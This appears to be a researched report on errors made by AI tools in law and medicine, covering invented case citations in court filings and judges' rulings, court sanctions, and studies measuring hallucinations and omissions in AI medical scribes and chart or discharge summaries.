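The leading English judgment is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, from June 2025, in which two High Court judges considered two cases together. In Ayinde's case, a homeless man's dispute with a council, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a claim for about £89 million against Qatar National Bank, a solicitor had relied on research the client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 cases cited in that claim, 18 did not exist, and many of the others did not contain the quoted words or support the argument.

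The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators. They concluded that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt of court proceedings but chose not to start any, partly because she was very junior. They also held that guidance alone was not enough, and that the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical measures to make sure lawyers check their work.

Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists 100 confirmed and suspected cases in the United Kingdom by late October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales Court Cases* (2026) reports that journalists who searched published judgments found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. The two counts use different definitions, and neither shows how many filings contain errors.

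Some of the lawyers who cited invented authorities work for the state. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes the Guardian, describes a senior Crown prosecutor who cited an invented precedent to the High Court. The judges called the explanation unsatisfactory. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search.

In another case, a police officer investigating a serious assault did give the AI system a source document, uploading a transcript of interviews with the mother to Microsoft's Copilot. According to Bot Mutiny, the officer asked for a victim's statement that would achieve the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but condemned preparing a witness statement this way. The officer asked for something other than an accurate account, so even a system that usually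 follows its source might have exaggerated.

### When the error is in a ruling

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew faulty rulings. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had issued an opinion in a securities case that contained false quotations and misstated outcomes. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had issued an order on a challenged state law about diversity programmes, and the order named the wrong parties and misquoted the law. In letters to a senator that October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order from information on the public docket.

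Courts have set aside other rulings on review. Charlotin records that in May 2026 Georgia's supreme court dealt with two invented and two misrepresented cases in *Payne v. State*, a criminal matter. The entry names both a prosecutor and a judge. The court set aside the trial court's order and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities.

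A false authority can do more harm in a ruling than in a brief. An opponent may catch the mistake in a brief before anyone acts on it, but a ruling takes effect at once, and others may cite it. Rule 11 does not apply to judges, so the usual remedies are a corrected ruling or an appeal.

### The duties behind the sanctions

Besides the signature rules, courts rely on lawyers' general duties of competence, honesty towards the court and supervision of staff. In July 2024, the American Bar Association applied such duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The association's opinions are advisory, but most states base their binding rules on its model rules. According to Vaquill, the opinion requires managers to set clear policies on AI use, and how much checking it requires depends on the tool and the task.

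The judges in *Farris* wrote that lawyers must "carefully examine the accuracy of every citation they present", whatever tool they used. That gives lawyers little basis for checking court papers less carefully when they use an established legal product instead of a chatbot. Less checking may be reasonable for a list of search results, which the lawyer will read anyway.

Some states are adding verification requirements to their court rules. A 2026 Florida rule requires people to verify in their filings that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* describes proposals in Texas and California. In June 2026 the Texas Supreme Court gave preliminary approval to a rule under which anyone who signs a filing represents that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. California's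 bar has proposed that the duty of honesty towards courts expressly include verifying that authorities exist and are accurate.

The wording matters because the easiest check, whether a case exists, would have missed every problem in *Farris*. Texas's proposal mentions quotations and holdings, so it clearly covers the false quotations and probably the description of *Washington*. It's less clear that "fabricated" covers an honest misreading of a real case. Florida's "accurately cited" could cover such a misreading, or it could mean only that the name, volume and page are right.

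Not every court thinks it needs a new rule on AI. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI and decided against it, according to Vaquill, while the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement only on the firm in *Lnu*. Existing rules already prohibit filing invented law, so a new rule would probably help mainly by warning people who don't know that AI can invent it.

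### Would heavier penalties help?

One argument for heavier penalties is that invented cases waste other people's time. Judges and their staff have to look for them, opponents have to answer them, and clients such as Farris have to wait. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports judges' complaints that fake cases distract from the merits. Liu and colleagues quote an Indiana federal court, which observed in February 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct".

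A simple calculation supports that view. If one faulty filing in fifty led to the median $3,000 penalty, the expected penalty per faulty filing would be $60, less than many lawyers charge for an hour of checking. Nobody knows the real proportion, and the figure leaves out discipline, lost clients and embarrassment. But the fine alone may do little to deter a careless lawyer.

Judges disagree about how severely to treat lawyers who file false citations. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit bankruptcy appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care. Judge Hamilton, dissenting, found "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations" and would have imposed sanctions like those in the court's other recent cases.

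The main argument against relying on heavier penalties is that they cannot deter people who don't know they are doing anything wrong. About 60% of the US entries involve people without lawyers. Liu and colleagues point out that these litigants often don't know that AI can invent cases and can't afford the databases needed to verify them. Large fines could lead them to give up AI altogether, while lawyers with subscriptions kept using it. Checking is easier in Canada, where a free public database covers nearly all recent judgments.

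This argument is much weaker for lawyers, who have had years of warnings since *Mata*. But courts want lawyers to report errors as soon as they discover them, and a lawyer who expects suspension may stay silent and hope that nobody notices. *Fletcher* and *Lnu* reduce this problem by making honesty count in the lawyer's favour, and heavier penalties would still need to include a large enough reduction for honesty.

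There is little evidence on whether sanctions deter invented citations. Liu and colleagues found that filings with invented citations kept growing while courts increased sanctions. Sanctions did not stop the problem, but AI use was also growing, so the number might have risen faster without them. The decline in 2026 is also hard to interpret. It followed some large penalties, but it also followed improvements in the tools, and a decision can come many months after the filing that led to it.

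Comparing lawyers with self-represented people might help show whether sanctions work, because the fines fall mostly on lawyers. Liu and colleagues report that self-represented people's share of the cases has risen every year. That could be because sanctions are making lawyers more careful, or because more people without lawyers are using chatbots. Meanwhile, the number of US decisions involving lawyers was already 74% higher by October 2026 than in all of 2025.

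Penalties may also change the kind of error without reducing the total. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. A lawyer who fears a fine for an invented case can confirm in a few minutes that every case exists and still file a brief like Howe's.

Raising the chance of getting caught is probably better than raising the fine, at least for careless lawyers. *Noland* does this by giving opponents a financial reason to check citations. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) lists a proposal by Shay Elbaum that anyone who cites an unpublished case should attach a copy. That would expose many invented cases before a judge had to search for them, although *Mata* shows that AI can forge the copy too. Attaching copies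 would do little about misquoted published decisions. Another proposal, from Oliver Roberts, would require courts to report AI-related sanctions to the office that administers the federal courts. This would give a more complete count than one researcher can collect.

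## How accurate are AI-drafted notes of a medical visit?

An AI scribe's draft note becomes part of the patient's record once the clinician signs it. The next doctor to read it was not at the visit and usually has no recording to check it against. *One note in three*, by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), is one of the most detailed counts of errors in these drafts. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the notes.

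### Three scribes, 142 consultations

Of the 142 consultations, 57 were recordings of British doctors talking to actors who played patients, and 45 were simulated American clinic visits. Fox and colleagues wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Two products, which the study calls Scribe B and Scribe C, worked from the audio. Scribe A received a transcript and wrote two notes per consultation in different formats. One consultation had a note only from Scribe C, so there were 565 notes in total.

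Language models did nearly all the checking. Claude Opus 5 checked every note twelve times. In each of the first eleven passes it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each received the full note and transcript and were told to reject the proposed error if they could defend the note at all. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. This left 618 of the 5,898 errors, or about one in ten.

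Suppose a patient says she gave up smoking "about ten years ago" and the draft has only "ex-smoker". A first pass might flag the missing date, but the challengers would probably reject that flag because many doctors would write the same thing. If the draft listed her as a current smoker, they would have no grounds to reject the flag.

The 618 findings include duplicates, because two passes could catch the same mistake. One way of merging the duplicates leaves about 265 errors, and another leaves between 352 and 529. Counting notes instead of findings avoids this problem. At least one finding appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, which gives the 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). This is a broad answer-level error rate, since a note could fail for leaving something out or putting it under the wrong heading as well as for an unsupported statement. If the rate carried over to practice,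 a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would receive about six drafts a day with at least one finding.

The pooled figure may not apply to live visits, because the rate varied widely with the type of consultation. It was 43.4% for the British recordings, 28.3% for the American ones and about 17% for the consultations that Fox and colleagues wrote. A likely reason is that written dialogue is tidier than spoken conversation. If so, live visits could produce more errors than the pooled figure indicates.

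Error rates also varied by product, with errors in 21.3% of Scribe A's notes, 40.4% of Scribe B's and 42.3% of Scribe C's. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, mainly because Scribe A worked from a transcript and did not have to recognize speech. Scribe A also produced half of the notes, which lowered the overall error rate. Weighting the products equally would give a rate of about 35%.

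### Why there is a second figure of 24.8%

None of the three scribes had access to a patient record, although a scribe in a hospital often does. This probably inflated two kinds of error. First, when a patient's name was inaudible or nobody mentioned the patient's sex, the scribes tended to make up the missing detail, which a scribe with access could have taken from the chart. Second, they turned vague times into dates. When a patient said that the pain "started yesterday", Scribe C wrote "beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026", apparently counting back from the day of the test.

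Excluding the invented identities lowers the share of notes with an error to 27.3%, and excluding the invented dates as well lowers it to 24.8%. Neither number estimates the error rate of a scribe connected to the patient's chart, because access to a chart prevents some errors and makes others possible, such as copying an old prescription into today's note.

In *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026), two Amsterdam cardiologists describe the benefits and remaining problems of their hospital's AI scribe, which is built into Epic, a widely used electronic record. When a patient mentions a "diuretic", the scribe can match the word to the prescription for furosemide 20 mg in the chart. But it also rendered the heart drug nebivolol as a Dutch phrase meaning "patient reports no fun". After a patient described having had cancer, one draft included the advice "continue chemotherapy",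 which is not a cardiologist's decision. Meijer and de Jong did not count errors, so their account shows that such mistakes still happen when the scribe has access to the chart, but not how often.

### Blind checks by two clinicians

A physician co-author reviewed 30 of the proposed errors without knowing which had survived the challenge, and agreed with 20 of the 21 that had. A clinician with no other part in the study reviewed 12 more surviving errors and agreed with all of them. These samples are small. Even if only 80% of the surviving errors were real, a random sample of 12 would contain only real ones about 7% of the time.

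The clinicians also reviewed suspected errors that the models had rejected, nine for one clinician and four for the other, and judged all of them to be real. The models may therefore have rejected many real errors, in which case 31.3% is too low. Or clinicians may tend to agree with whatever a checker flags, since these two dismissed only one of 46 items. Including some flags known to be false would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

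There are other reasons to think the count is too low. Claude Opus 5 set aside 7,780 proposed errors as unimportant, and nobody reviewed them. The count also leaves out errors that none of the twelve passes noticed. It depends heavily on how strict the challenge is, too. With a more lenient instruction, the same model found fault with nearly every note in a sample.

No real patients took part, and all the consultations were in English and from primary care or outpatient clinics. Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI output. They used none of the company's products in the count, but Composo stands to gain if buyers worry about errors. They published every finding with the relevant words from the transcript, but did not name the scribes or release the notes, citing the scribes' terms of service. Outsiders can therefore repeat the method but can't verify the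 figures for each scribe.

### What the scribes got wrong

Fox and colleagues grouped similar findings. The table shows six of these groups, and the number of consultations best indicates how widespread each one was.

| Error | Findings | Consultations | Scribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy or medication details missing or wrong | 111 | 33 | A, B, C |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A, B, C |
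| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | A |
| Examination recorded for a remote visit | 42 | 10 | B, C |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A, B, C |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | A, B |

In one consultation the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but Scribe B left the answer out of a note that also recorded a new prescription. A pharmacist or another doctor who relied on that note could not tell whether anyone had asked about allergies.

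One recording did not capture the patient's name clearly, and Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. A clinician would probably notice that error, but a wrong name that was an ordinary surname would be harder to spot, at least in a system that did not already display the patient's name.

A doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. Scribe A recorded the doctor's advice but not the diagnosis, so a later reader would find a treatment plan with no reason for it. Only Scribe A left out the diagnosis, and it did so in both note formats, which suggests the cause was more likely the product's design than chance.

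During a telephone call about a rash, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Scribe C still wrote a physical examination section describing the rash. The description came from the patient, but the next doctor to read the note would assume that a clinician had seen the rash.

One type of error is recording a plan as an event. A patient still had to arrange an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, with the reception desk, but Scribe C listed it as performed in the clinic that day. Someone who read the note might look for a result, or assume the test was normal and never book it.

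A clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, then immediately changed it to an arm brace. Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied". Fox and colleagues could not place this error in any published classification. It would also be hard for a simple checker to catch, because the transcript does mention a thumb spica. All 11 findings come from one consultation and amount to about two separate errors, so they cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is.

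Switching products would probably not avoid most of these errors. Fox and colleagues sorted the errors into eleven broad types, and for nine of these, at least two products made that type of error on the same consultation. They also cite an Oxford hospital trust's evaluation of four scribes, which found that accuracy depended more on the clinical setting than on the product.

### How human notes compare

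Fox and colleagues had no human notes for comparison, so their study can't show whether a clinician would have done better. The US Veterans Health Administration has compared AI notes with human ones. According to HealthDay (2026), Ashok Reddy and colleagues gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers. Thirty raters scored the notes on ten qualities, each worth up to five points, without knowing who or what had written them.

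Human notes scored higher than AI-drafted notes in all five cases, and the difference was statistically significant in three. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes, New Study Finds* (2026) gives the average scores, out of 50, for those three cases.

| Case | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Back pain, with background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 |
| Chest pain, with both speakers in masks | 42.2 | 34.8 |
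| Heart failure, with a nurse care manager | 38.4 | 32.8 |

In the other two cases, at least one speaker had an accent, and the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

The AI notes also scored lower on each of the ten qualities. On the five-point scale, the largest gaps were 1.23 points for thoroughness, 1.06 for organisation and 1.03 for usefulness. These scores measure quality rather than error rates. A disorganised note can be entirely faithful to the visit, although the thoroughness score comes closer to measuring omissions.

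In the back pain case, which had background noise, the AI notes averaged about two points out of five on each quality, although the human notes scored higher on this case than on the other two in the table. The human note-writers evidently had little trouble with the recording, so the noise probably disrupted the AI scribes' speech recognition. This was the only noisy recording, though, and a different one might have produced a much smaller gap between the human and AI notes. This case also accounts for a good part of the difference in the pooled scores.

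The human note-takers had an advantage because they wrote from recordings and had no patients waiting. The raters also compared the human notes with unedited AI drafts, which a clinician is supposed to correct before signing. Federal Practitioner reports that contracts prevented Reddy and colleagues from interpreting the results for individual vendors, so one or two products could have done well despite the averages.

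A smaller trial instead scored the AI notes higher. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from outpatient appointments, using eight of the same kinds of score. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6, though 18 pairs are too few to settle which are better. The AI notes were more thorough (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) but slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83). The human notes in this trial came from clinicians' normal practice, which may explain much of the disagreement between the studies, because a busy doctor leaves out things that someone with a recording and no other duties would include.

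### Hallucinations in physicians' notes

Suki, which sells an AI scribe, published its own comparison in October 2025. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, by Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, used recordings of 97 real outpatient visits in five specialties. For each visit, Suki's product wrote one note, and a physician who had not been there wrote another from the same recording and transcript. Two reviewers from the visit's specialty scored both notes without knowing which was which. They marked hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

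One explanation for the 20% is that physicians also write things nobody said. A doctor who has written "no acute distress" in thousands of notes may write it again from habit. These physicians were not at the visits, so they could not have been recording something they saw there.

The reviewers may also have applied the word "hallucinated" loosely. Their form asked whether any inaccuracies were "due to hallucinated content", so one reviewer might have answered yes for an invented symptom and another for a reasonable inference or an ordinary mistake. The notes were labeled "Model 1" and "Model 2", which could have led reviewers to expect machine errors in both.

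On either explanation, 31% overstates how much worse the AI scribe was than the physicians. The difference was 11 percentage points, and a stricter or looser definition would probably have changed the physicians' figure as well as the scribe's. The study by Fox and colleagues reports a similar figure, 31.3%, but only by coincidence, because it includes omissions and misplaced text and counts only errors that two models confirmed.

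The physicians' notes and the AI scribe's notes scored almost the same for overall quality, at 4.25 and 4.20 out of 5. Reviewers found the AI notes more thorough but longer, less accurate and more likely to contain contradictions. Even so, they preferred the AI note 47% of the time and the physician's note 39% of the time.

The selection of visits may have helped the AI scribe. Palm and colleagues screened 930 visits and found 126 eligible, after excluding recordings too poor to transcribe and any that could identify the patient. The Veterans study suggests that scribes do worst with poor audio. In each specialty, one physician wrote all the human notes, so an unusually careful or careless writer could have shifted the comparison. All five authors also had ties to Suki, but the study found more hallucinations in the AI notes than in the physicians', a result the vendor would be unlikely to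 choose to report.

### Why omissions dominate the simulated audits

In a simulated audit, researchers play scripted visits to a scribe and compare its notes with what the script contained. Because they know in advance what belongs in the note, they are well placed to notice what is missing. Fox and colleagues summarise several of these audits:

- Biro and colleagues (2025) had trainee doctors read scripted visits to two commercial products. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.
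- Anderson and colleagues (2025) played 14 simulated visits to five products, and 76.3% of the errors were omissions.
- Arko and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial tools, and 71% of the errors were omissions.
- Kernberg and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT-4 to write notes from transcripts. They counted 23.6 errors per case, of which 86.3% were omissions.

A British audit by Draper and colleagues (2026) also found that most errors were omissions, as did physicians who reviewed draft notes of their own visits in a pilot at UC Davis. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha and colleagues (2025) rated the notes from six scribes used in Canadian primary care as good to excellent, but the notes left out some information.

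These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't show how much a product leaves out. If a scribe almost never invents anything, omissions will make up a high share of its errors even if it omits very little. The ChatGPT-4 results are also old, and they come from a general chatbot, not a finished scribe.

In the study by Fox and colleagues, omissions were only 23.1% of the confirmed errors. The share is low in large part because of the challenge stage, where the models upheld 24.6% of the proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. A model can easily confirm that a dose in the note differs from the dose in the transcript. Whether a missing remark about sleep belonged in the note is a matter of opinion, and the models had instructions to give the note the benefit of the doubt. The low share is therefore weak evidence that newer scribes have stopped leaving things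 out.

Some facts are missing from AI-drafted notes because they were never in the recording, so omitting them is not a failure of faithfulness. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues measured this in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), using 100 simulated interviews about patients' medicines. Pharmacists wore camera glasses, with the medicine packets in view. The researchers built a scribe on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran it once with video and sound and once with sound alone.

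The scribe omitted 358 of the 2,160 details the researchers checked when it had only sound, and 10 when it also had video. The biggest difference was in the strength and form of each medicine, such as a 20 mg tablet. The scribe got these right 97% of the time with video but only 28% without it, probably because people rarely read aloud what they can both see on a box.

The gap between audio and video would be smaller in most consultations, because interviews about medicine packets are close to the worst case for a scribe that uses only audio, and Menz and colleagues had refined their instructions using video. Video also did little to prevent wrong statements. There were 36 with video and 52 without, a difference that could be due to chance. In one of the 36, the scribe recorded no known allergies for a patient allergic to prawns.

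### Ontario's test of 20 approved products

Ontario's government tested AI scribes before approving them for doctors to buy, and the results became public through an audit. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers the work of Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency. Supply Ontario sent the same two simulated recordings to every vendor, and medical professionals reviewed the notes that came back. They found inaccuracies in the notes of all 20 vendors that won approval:

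- Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine made things up, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests or the finding "no masses found".
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

These figures are the share of products that made an error, which can be higher than the share of notes that contain one. If each vendor submitted two notes, then between 12 and 24 of the 40 notes, or 30% to 60%, had a wrong drug. With only two recordings, one indistinct drug name could have caused the error in all 12 products. That would still be a serious failure, but a test with 50 recordings might give a much lower rate.

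On the other hand, vendors could have made their products look better than they were. They produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them. Nobody watched, so a vendor could have run a recording through its system several times and sent in the best result.

Accuracy also had little influence on who won approval. It counted for about 4% of the score (20 of 530 points), while a business presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A vendor could have scored zero on accuracy and still passed, because it needed 371 points in total but no minimum for accuracy. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 on accuracy. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future purchases, but it rejected the recommendation to give accuracy and security more weight, arguing that the combined weight of its mandatory and technical criteria was appropriate.

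The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the hallucinations had occurred in testing and not in use with doctors, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. That is true of these notes, but the test was meant to predict how the products would behave with patients, and Ontario approved them after seeing the errors. A stronger reply would be that the products have changed since the test. The test notes predate April 2025, when approved vendors could start selling to doctors, so they are more than a year and a half old.

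### From an error to an injury

The studies so far measure the potential for harm. The audit of five products by Anderson and colleagues found an average of three errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm, according to Federal Practitioner. Fox and colleagues graded 476 of 617 confirmed findings as critical, meaning they could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. That proportion doesn't apply to all errors, because their filters had already removed most of the minor ones.

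One of their examples shows how an error in a note could injure a patient. A patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies, but the answer was inaudible on the recording, and Scribe B's note listed an allergy to aspirin. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who believed the note might withhold it. The visit was simulated, so nobody had to act on the note.

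With a real patient, it could be hard to trace an injury to the draft. An investigator would need the recording to show what people said, the original draft to show what the scribe wrote, and the signed note to show what the clinician changed. According to Meijer and de Jong, the Amsterdam hospital keeps the audio for only a week after the scribe produces the note. If a patient were injured six months later because the note omitted an allergy, a hospital or a court would have the signed note and two people's memories of the conversation. It might be impossible to tell whether the scribe left the allergy out, the clinician deleted it, or the patient never mentioned it.

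## How faithful are AI summaries of a patient's existing record?

Doctors spend a good part of their day reading old notes. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), a study of one hospital's summarising tool, cites research showing that notes grew 60% longer in a decade and that physicians spend over five minutes reviewing a single chart. AI systems now do some of this reading. They condense a chart before a clinic visit, answer questions about it, or draft the discharge summary, which tells the patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. They work from everything that earlier clinicians, and increasingly AI scribes, have put in the record, rather than from a conversation.

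### Why a chart is harder to summarise than a conversation

Many people write in a patient's chart, often by copying an earlier note and changing a few lines, whereas a transcript records a single consultation in order. The fictional entries below concern a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. Warfarin and apixaban both prevent clots, and taking them together can cause dangerous bleeding.

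> 3 March, admission note: Takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation.
>
> 4 March, cardiology note: Stop warfarin. Start apixaban 5 mg twice daily.
>
> 5 March, ward note: Takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation. Walking well.
>
> 6 March, 10 a.m., medication order: Reduce apixaban to 2.5 mg twice daily.

The patient goes home on the afternoon of 6 March. A correct summary is "Switched from warfarin to apixaban, now 2.5 mg twice daily."

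The line "Takes warfarin" appears in two of the three notes, the admission note and the ward doctor's. The ward doctor's note is newer than the cardiologist's, but the ward doctor had copied that line from the admission note and added only the remark about walking. A model that relied on the latest note would get the drug wrong, and a checker that looked for a supporting passage would find two and miss the error.

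If a patient's dose changes after midnight on the day of discharge, a summary drafted at midnight could name the right drug but give the old dose. The draft would be faithful to the chart as it stood then, but wrong by the time the patient left. Running the system again at noon might not correct the dose, because the new one is in a medication order and some systems read only notes.

A summary also has to leave out nearly all of the record, so the model must judge what matters. *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, an October 2026 article on hospital documentation, warns that condensing a record can remove qualifiers such as timing and uncertainty. For example, a model could easily shorten "possible pneumonia, awaiting scan" to "pneumonia".

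Reviewers have found mistakes of this kind in AI summaries of emergency visits. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested older GPT models and describes one summary that misreported a painkiller a doctor had ordered but the patient never received. Two others presented the plan from a shift handover as the final plan. Models can also invent a reason for something that did happen. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary attributed a higher dose of the diabetes drug metformin to worsening blood sugar. The doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting one, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test.

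### AI and physician discharge summaries compared

For *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had GPT-4 Turbo write the narrative part of the discharge summary for 100 randomly chosen hospital stays. Twenty-two physicians compared each AI narrative with the physician-written version without knowing which was which. Fourteen of these reviewers, all hospital doctors, also checked both versions for errors against the full set of notes, and two of them reviewed each stay.

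| Average errors per summary | AI | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Total | 2.91 | 1.82 |

Omissions account for about four-fifths of the gap. The researchers counted hallucinations separately from inaccuracies, and the physicians did no better than the model on hallucinations. Some of the statements counted as physicians' hallucinations may have been true, since the doctor writing the summary could know things that weren't in the notes.

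Reviewers rated the overall quality of the AI summaries 3.67 out of 5 and the physicians' summaries 3.77, and had no clear preference. They found the AI summaries more concise but less comprehensive, which fits the higher number of omissions.

The reviewers also scored each error's potential harm from 0 to 7. The average was almost the same for AI errors (1.35) and physician errors (1.34). But the AI summaries contained more errors, and as whole documents they averaged 0.84, against 0.36 for the physicians' summaries. Both are below 1, the score for minor distress or inconvenience. Six AI errors and five physician errors could have caused permanent harm, and ten of these 11 were omissions. Checking only that each sentence in a summary had support in the notes would have missed those ten.

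The hospital stays were easier to summarize than many. They lasted three to six days, involved no transfer between specialties and produced few enough notes to fit within an early GPT-4 model's input limit. But GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023 and the analysis from July 2024, so the AI results are dated, while the physicians' results probably still hold.

Other comparisons have been more favorable to the AI. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians who revised summaries to meet a quality standard changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Reviewers in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* rated one-line AI summaries above physicians' for accuracy and completeness. Emergency doctors write those summaries under pressure, and nobody recorded which notes they had time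 to open, so the result may reflect their working conditions as much as the model's ability.

### MedAgentBrief at Stanford

The San Francisco researchers worked from old records. In a pilot at Stanford, doctors received AI summaries of patients they were about to send home. From 1 August to 11 October 2025, a system called MedAgentBrief emailed 11 hospital physicians a new draft for each of their patients every night. It used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and worked in three steps, which Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, describe:

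1. The model drafts a summary from the admission note and the most recent progress note.
2. It goes through the other progress notes in date order, adds what seems important, and tags each new statement with the note it came from.
3. It checks the summary for claims that the notes don't support and deals with them, and software then turns the tags into citations.

The second step is meant to catch what a single pass would miss. In an earlier test on 30 patients, senior physicians picked three facts per patient that every good summary should include. GPT-4o included 48% of these facts when it wrote the summary in one pass and 65% when it used the three steps. Some of the missing facts may never have appeared in the notes, because the physicians chose them from the final human summary.

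Contradictions were less common than omissions in that test but could be subtle. According to one summary, a patient had started apixaban, when doctors had switched the patient to it from fondaparinux, another anticoagulant. The next doctor would not learn about the earlier drug or think to ask why it was changed.

The pilot covered 384 discharges, and physicians used the AI text in 219 of them (57%). They gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25% of the summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and made-up content in 2% (epocrates, *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout*, 2026). With only 100 summaries, the true rate of made-up content could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

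All three rates are probably too low. The physicians had used 88 of the 100 summaries they gave feedback on. They gave feedback on only 12 of the 165 they didn't use, and if they tended to discard bad drafts, the feedback missed many of the worst ones. They were also treating patients at the time, while the San Francisco reviewers' job was to search the notes for mistakes.

The physicians never reported a wrong citation. That may mean that the citations were right, or that few people opened them.

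Some omissions came from the system's design. epocrates reports that the summaries left out events that happened after the overnight draft, and laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes. A better language model would not fix these omissions, but drafting on the morning of discharge with access to those results might. Other omissions were failures of judgement. The journal paper, as quoted in TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, mentions missing plans for stable chronic conditions and "incomplete conveyance of diagnostic uncertainty or competing diagnoses".

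Physicians rated 88 of the 100 unedited summaries as having no potential for harm, 11 as having some potential for mild harm, and one as likely to cause moderate harm. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes the last case, in which the summary said that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the nine-day treatment was already complete and that the oral antibiotics were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers decided that the summary posed no risk, but a family doctor who read it could easily mistake the oral antibiotics for the end of the treatment and stop them once the patient seemed well.

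The effect on time was small. Of seven physicians with earlier data for comparison, five became faster, by up to 2.9 minutes per summary, and two became slower. The change was not statistically significant, yet the physicians believed they were saving more than ten minutes. Stanford's researchers think revising a draft feels like less effort than starting from nothing.

Average burnout fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1.33 is the usual threshold for clinically significant burnout. That is a large change, but it was measured in ten physicians, two of whom got worse, and there was no comparison group. An easier season on the ward or enthusiasm for a new tool could explain part of it.

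The hospital kept MedAgentBrief running for six months after the pilot and switched it off in April 2026, before introducing a similar tool from its electronic record supplier. The error rates therefore apply to a product that Stanford's doctors no longer use.

### Assistants that answer questions from the chart

Stanford also built ChatEHR, a chat window inside the electronic record. A doctor chooses which data to load, then requests a summary or asks a question, such as whether the patient has had recent chemotherapy. If the record is too long for one input, the system splits it, processes the parts separately and combines the results. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports 23,000 sessions in the first three months after ChatEHR launched in September 2025.

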